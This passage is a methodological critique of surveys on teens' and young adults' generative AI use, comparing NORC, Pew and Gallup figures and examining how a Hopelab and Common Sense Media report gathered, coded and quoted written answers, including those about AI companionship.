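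The generative AI report's figure for schoolwork, 46%, is a share of users, while McClain and colleagues' figure, 54%, is a share of all teens. As shares of everyone surveyed, the figures are 23% and 54%, a much wider gap. Some of that gap arises because Pew's sample was younger, and presumably nearly all at school, and because Pew asked whether teens had "ever" used chatbots for schoolwork. Pew's repeated question about ChatGPT is better evidence that use has grown. Faverio and Sidoti link to a January 2025 analysis that put the share of teens who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork at about a quarter, double the 2023 level.

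Growth has since slowed. Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) reports that weekly use rose four points over the past year, and Gallup describes use as essentially unchanged. Most of the increase since NORC's survey had therefore happened by 2025. Gallup's two surveys covered slightly different ages. The 2025 survey, reported in Gallup's *How American Youth View AI*, covered people aged 13 to 28.

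The racial difference in weekly use that NORC found among 14- to 22-year-olds in 2023 was probably real, though its size remains uncertain. Opt-in respondents were a possible explanation, but Pew used only a probability-based panel and found the same pattern in daily use. In Pew's survey, 35% of Black and 33% of Hispanic teens used chatbots daily, compared with 22% of white teens. Unlike NORC, Pew also found a difference in overall use, with about seven in ten Black and Hispanic teens using chatbots, compared with 58% of white teens.

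Attitudes are the hardest to compare. In Pew's survey, 36% of teens expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 15% for the worse, while the survey of 14- to 22-year-olds found 16% and 19%. Much of the apparent rise in optimism could be due to the answer options. Pew's 36% combines "very positive" (11%) with "somewhat positive" (25%), and a person who expected modest benefits and a few drawbacks could easily have chosen "both positive and negative" from NORC's list. Pew also asked about AI in general and about the next 20 years. Gallup, which asked the same questions about feelings in 2025 and 2026, found the opposite trend. The share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%.

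## How were young people's written answers gathered and analysed?

The survey's three open-ended questions let young people raise subjects that the researchers had not thought to list in the fixed-answer questions. Their written answers fill nine of the report's 35 pages and supply three of its seven key findings.

### Excitement and worry in the 14–22 survey

Respondents who said in Q23 that they expected AI to have mostly good effects on their own lives were then asked Q24A, "When it comes to generative AI, what are you most excited about?" Those who expected mostly bad effects were asked what they were most worried about (Q24B), and those who expected good and bad effects were asked both questions. The 24% who expected no effect or had no opinion were asked neither. About 57% of the sample were asked about excitement and 60% about worry.

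This spared people a question that might have made little sense to them, but it also excluded some useful answers, such as any fears optimists had of losing jobs to AI or any hopes pessimists had for better medicine. Some groups also missed the questions more often than others. Among Black respondents, 23% had no opinion on AI's future impact, compared with 16% of white and 14% of Latino respondents. Many people without an opinion had probably barely heard of generative AI, so the written answers come from the better-informed part of the sample.

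The key findings describe these respondents too narrowly. The fifth attributes the excitement to people who expected "mostly positive" effects, and the sixth attributes the worries to people who expected "mostly negative" ones. Someone who read only the key findings would think the questions went to two separate groups, but two footnotes correctly explain that people with mixed expectations got both. These people made up about 72% of those asked about excitement, 68% of those asked about worry, and more than half of everyone asked either question.

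The same survey handled written answers about social media better than those about AI. Madden and colleagues asked whether using social media made people feel better, worse, both or neither when they were depressed, stressed or anxious. They then invited all four groups to explain, and reported each group's answers separately. The AI report doesn't separate the answers of people with mixed views from everyone else's, so readers can't tell whether the two groups worried about different things.

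The choice of quotations may also mislead. Teens wrote seven of the 13 labelled quotations about excitement but only one of the 14 about worry. Teens and young adults were about equally likely to expect mostly harm, so the quotations are poor evidence that young people become more worried as they get older. Half of the quotations about worry come from LGBTQ+ respondents, who were less than a quarter of those eligible to answer. Winer and colleagues list amplifying the voices of LGBTQ+, Black and Latino young people among Hopelab's goals for the survey, which may explain part of the imbalance.

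### The 13–17 survey and its AI question

The third question began by telling teens that new tools like ChatGPT and My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, were "rapidly becoming a part of our lives". It then asked, "What's one thing adults should know about how teens use artificial intelligence (AI)?" Everyone in the 13–17 survey got this question, whether or not they had used AI. The report includes the answers because parents and other adults might monitor or influence teens' use of AI more heavily.

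SSRS reached the 1,545 teens through their parents, using its own Opinion Panel. According to SSRS, it added opt-in web panels to find more Black and LGBTQ+ teens. Teens answered online in English or Spanish. The news article *Teens are feeling pressured and burned out, study shows* reports a margin of error of ±3 percentage points. That implies a design effect of about 1.5, though rounding in the published margin allows anything from 1 to 2. The design effect of the 14–22 survey was much higher, at 4.6. The teen survey was therefore the more precise of the two, but it contributed only quotations to the AI report, not percentages.

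The page for Common Sense Media's *Unpacking Grind Culture in American Teens* (2024) links to the full questionnaire. The AI report prints the one question it used, but not a response rate or the number of teens from each panel.

The researchers wanted to learn from teens what adults didn't know, but they reached those teens through their parents. This may have made some teens hesitate to describe things their parents would forbid. Some did mention imitating a parent's voice to give permission and getting around parental passwords, but it is unknown how many others held back.

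Teens helped with the 13–17 survey before and after the fieldwork, but apparently not with the AI answers. SSRS first tested the questionnaire in 13 interviews. Winer and colleagues describe changes only to the questions about pressure, such as adding an option for things that made a pressure both better and worse. From February to April 2024, 19 teens who had not taken the survey helped interpret the results. They were split into four groups, for girls, boys, LGBTQ+ teens and teens of colour, and each group met three times.

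The published accounts of those sessions cover pressure, burnout, self-care and social media. In *Our kids are feeling the pressure*, Nesi, a psychologist who consulted on the study, lists five pieces of advice the groups had for adults, none of them about AI. The AI report's list of contributors credits no young people with work on the written answers, so adults probably interpreted those answers without young people's help.

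### What the wording invited

The question asked about "AI" without defining it. A footnote in the report says that this was broader than the generative AI covered in the survey of 14–22-year-olds, but most of the report's headings and summaries don't make the distinction. One girl wrote that teens used AI "to make games run faster", which is unlikely to mean a chatbot or an image generator. Others mentioned virtual reality games and photo filters. Some filters do generate images, but a short answer rarely shows which kind the writer meant.

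The report also inserted the narrower term, "generative AI", into some of the quotations it displays in large type. In the main text, a boy's answer begins "It is a tool". The large version replaces "It" with "[generative AI]", although the question was about AI. The Center for Digital Thriving later described the question as asking teens what adults were missing about "genAI use".

Because the question was about "teens", many respondents wrote about other people. "A lot of my friends use AI to cheat on assignments", wrote one boy. A girl thought "some people" wanted to use it in "really sexual ways". Asking about teens in general can make embarrassing subjects easier to mention, but readers can't tell a teen's own experience from something they saw a friend do or read in the news. Even "we" could mean the writer's friends or a whole generation.

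Asking for "one thing adults should know" also affected the answers. A teen who used AI for homework, music and advice had to choose one, and might well have picked the use adults were least likely to know about. The answers can therefore reveal uses that adults didn't expect, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use. The introduction may have influenced the answers too. Key finding 7 gives "the world is changing" as the teens' "key message", but the teens had just read that AI was rapidly becoming part of their lives.

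### From answers to themes

Analysts usually turn written answers into themes by *coding* them, which means giving each answer one or more labels for its subject and grouping the labels. The report doesn't describe its procedure, but it credits the work to named staff of the three partners and mentions no software, which suggests they read and coded the answers by hand.

The report leaves out most of what a reader would need to check this work:

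- It has no codebook, the list of codes with rules for applying them, so nobody else can repeat the analysis.
- It does not give the number of answers. The two questions in the 14–22 survey could have produced roughly 1,500 between them and the third question up to 1,545, but some people may have left the box blank.
- It gives no measure of agreement between coders. When two people code the same answers separately, frequent disagreement is a sign that the themes depend on who did the reading.
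- It does not count the answers in each theme.

The only published criterion for a theme is that it was "repeated across the dataset", so a subject could qualify whether it came up three times or 500. The Center for Digital Thriving and its partners acknowledge this limit in a footnote to the section on the 13–17 survey, where they describe the themes as the perspectives of some teens and disclaim "any suggestion of prevalence".

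The report is less careful elsewhere. It calls job losses "one of the largest worries" and attributes fears about privacy to "many young people", but publishes no counts to support either description. Key finding 7 displays five short quotations as if each came from a different person. The report's conclusion shows that two of them, "AI is very creepy" and "AI concerns me", are from one girl's answer, so at most four teens wrote the five quotations. Two others have the same label, "Latinx LGBTQ+ teen boy", and may also come from one person.

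According to the report, the partners edited quotations lightly to correct spelling, punctuation, capitalization and typing errors. A summary on Hopelab's website shows that they sometimes went further. It quotes a boy who said that teens used AI to cheat on everything and ended with "We even have it write our book reports lol". The report leaves out the "lol", which may have been a sign that he was joking or exaggerating.

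Most quotations are labelled with the writer's race or ethnicity, gender and age group, and some labels add LGBTQ+ identity. In the 13–17 survey, parents reported their child's ethnicity, while teens reported their own sexual orientation and gender identity. The labels show that the quotations come from a wide range of people, but not that a view was typical of the writer's group. The report prints about 90 labelled quotations in its section on the 13–17 survey, so even if each came from a different teen, the teens quoted would make up only about 6% of the sample.

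Hopelab's summary also confuses the two surveys. It lists the main themes from "over 1,500 teens" as access to information, creativity and human advancement. The report found these themes in answers to Q24A, which was part of the other survey.

### The companionship answers

Several teens described AI as company or comfort, a use missing from the 14–22 survey's list and the clearest contribution of the written answers. One girl wrote that teens used it "to pretend they have someone to talk to". Another wrote, "That robot makes me feel important." A third wrote that teens turned to AI because they were lonely and because real people could be "mean and judging".

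These answers are good evidence that some American teens were already using chatbots for company in the autumn of 2023, but they don't show how many. Of the ten labelled quotations in the report's passage on companionship, only the one about the robot is in the first person singular. The others refer to "teens", "people", "you" or "we", or to nobody in particular.

Counting the answers would not have reliably shown how many teens used AI for company. Teens who used it mainly for homework and only occasionally for company would probably have mentioned homework, making the count too low. The count could also have been too high, because several friends could have described the same teen's habit and some teens may have repeated what they had read or heard. The report is appropriately cautious in saying that AI is a conversation partner "for some teens", but Hopelab's summary says "many".

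The Center for Digital Thriving returned to the subject in the spring of 2025, holding six discussions with 10 teen advisors. Its memo on the discussions, *What Teens Are Saying About AI — Right Now*, opens with "It listens", an answer from the 2023 survey. The centre took this as a reminder that adults needed to listen better than "even the best bots".

One advisor had asked AI about an emotional problem to avoid a long talk with their parents, but did not really trust the replies and eventually talked to a parent. Another had tried mental health chatbots and found them impersonal. Ten advisors are too few to show how common either experience was, but a conversation could reveal motives and doubts that would not fit in a two-word answer.

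Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) describes a survey that asked teens directly about companionship, after giving them examples such as talking through feelings or role-playing with fictional characters. Its instructions counted ChatGPT if teens used it as a companion, but excluded homework helpers and image generators. These instructions addressed two problems with the 2023 question, which had left "AI" undefined and had not asked teens specifically about companionship.
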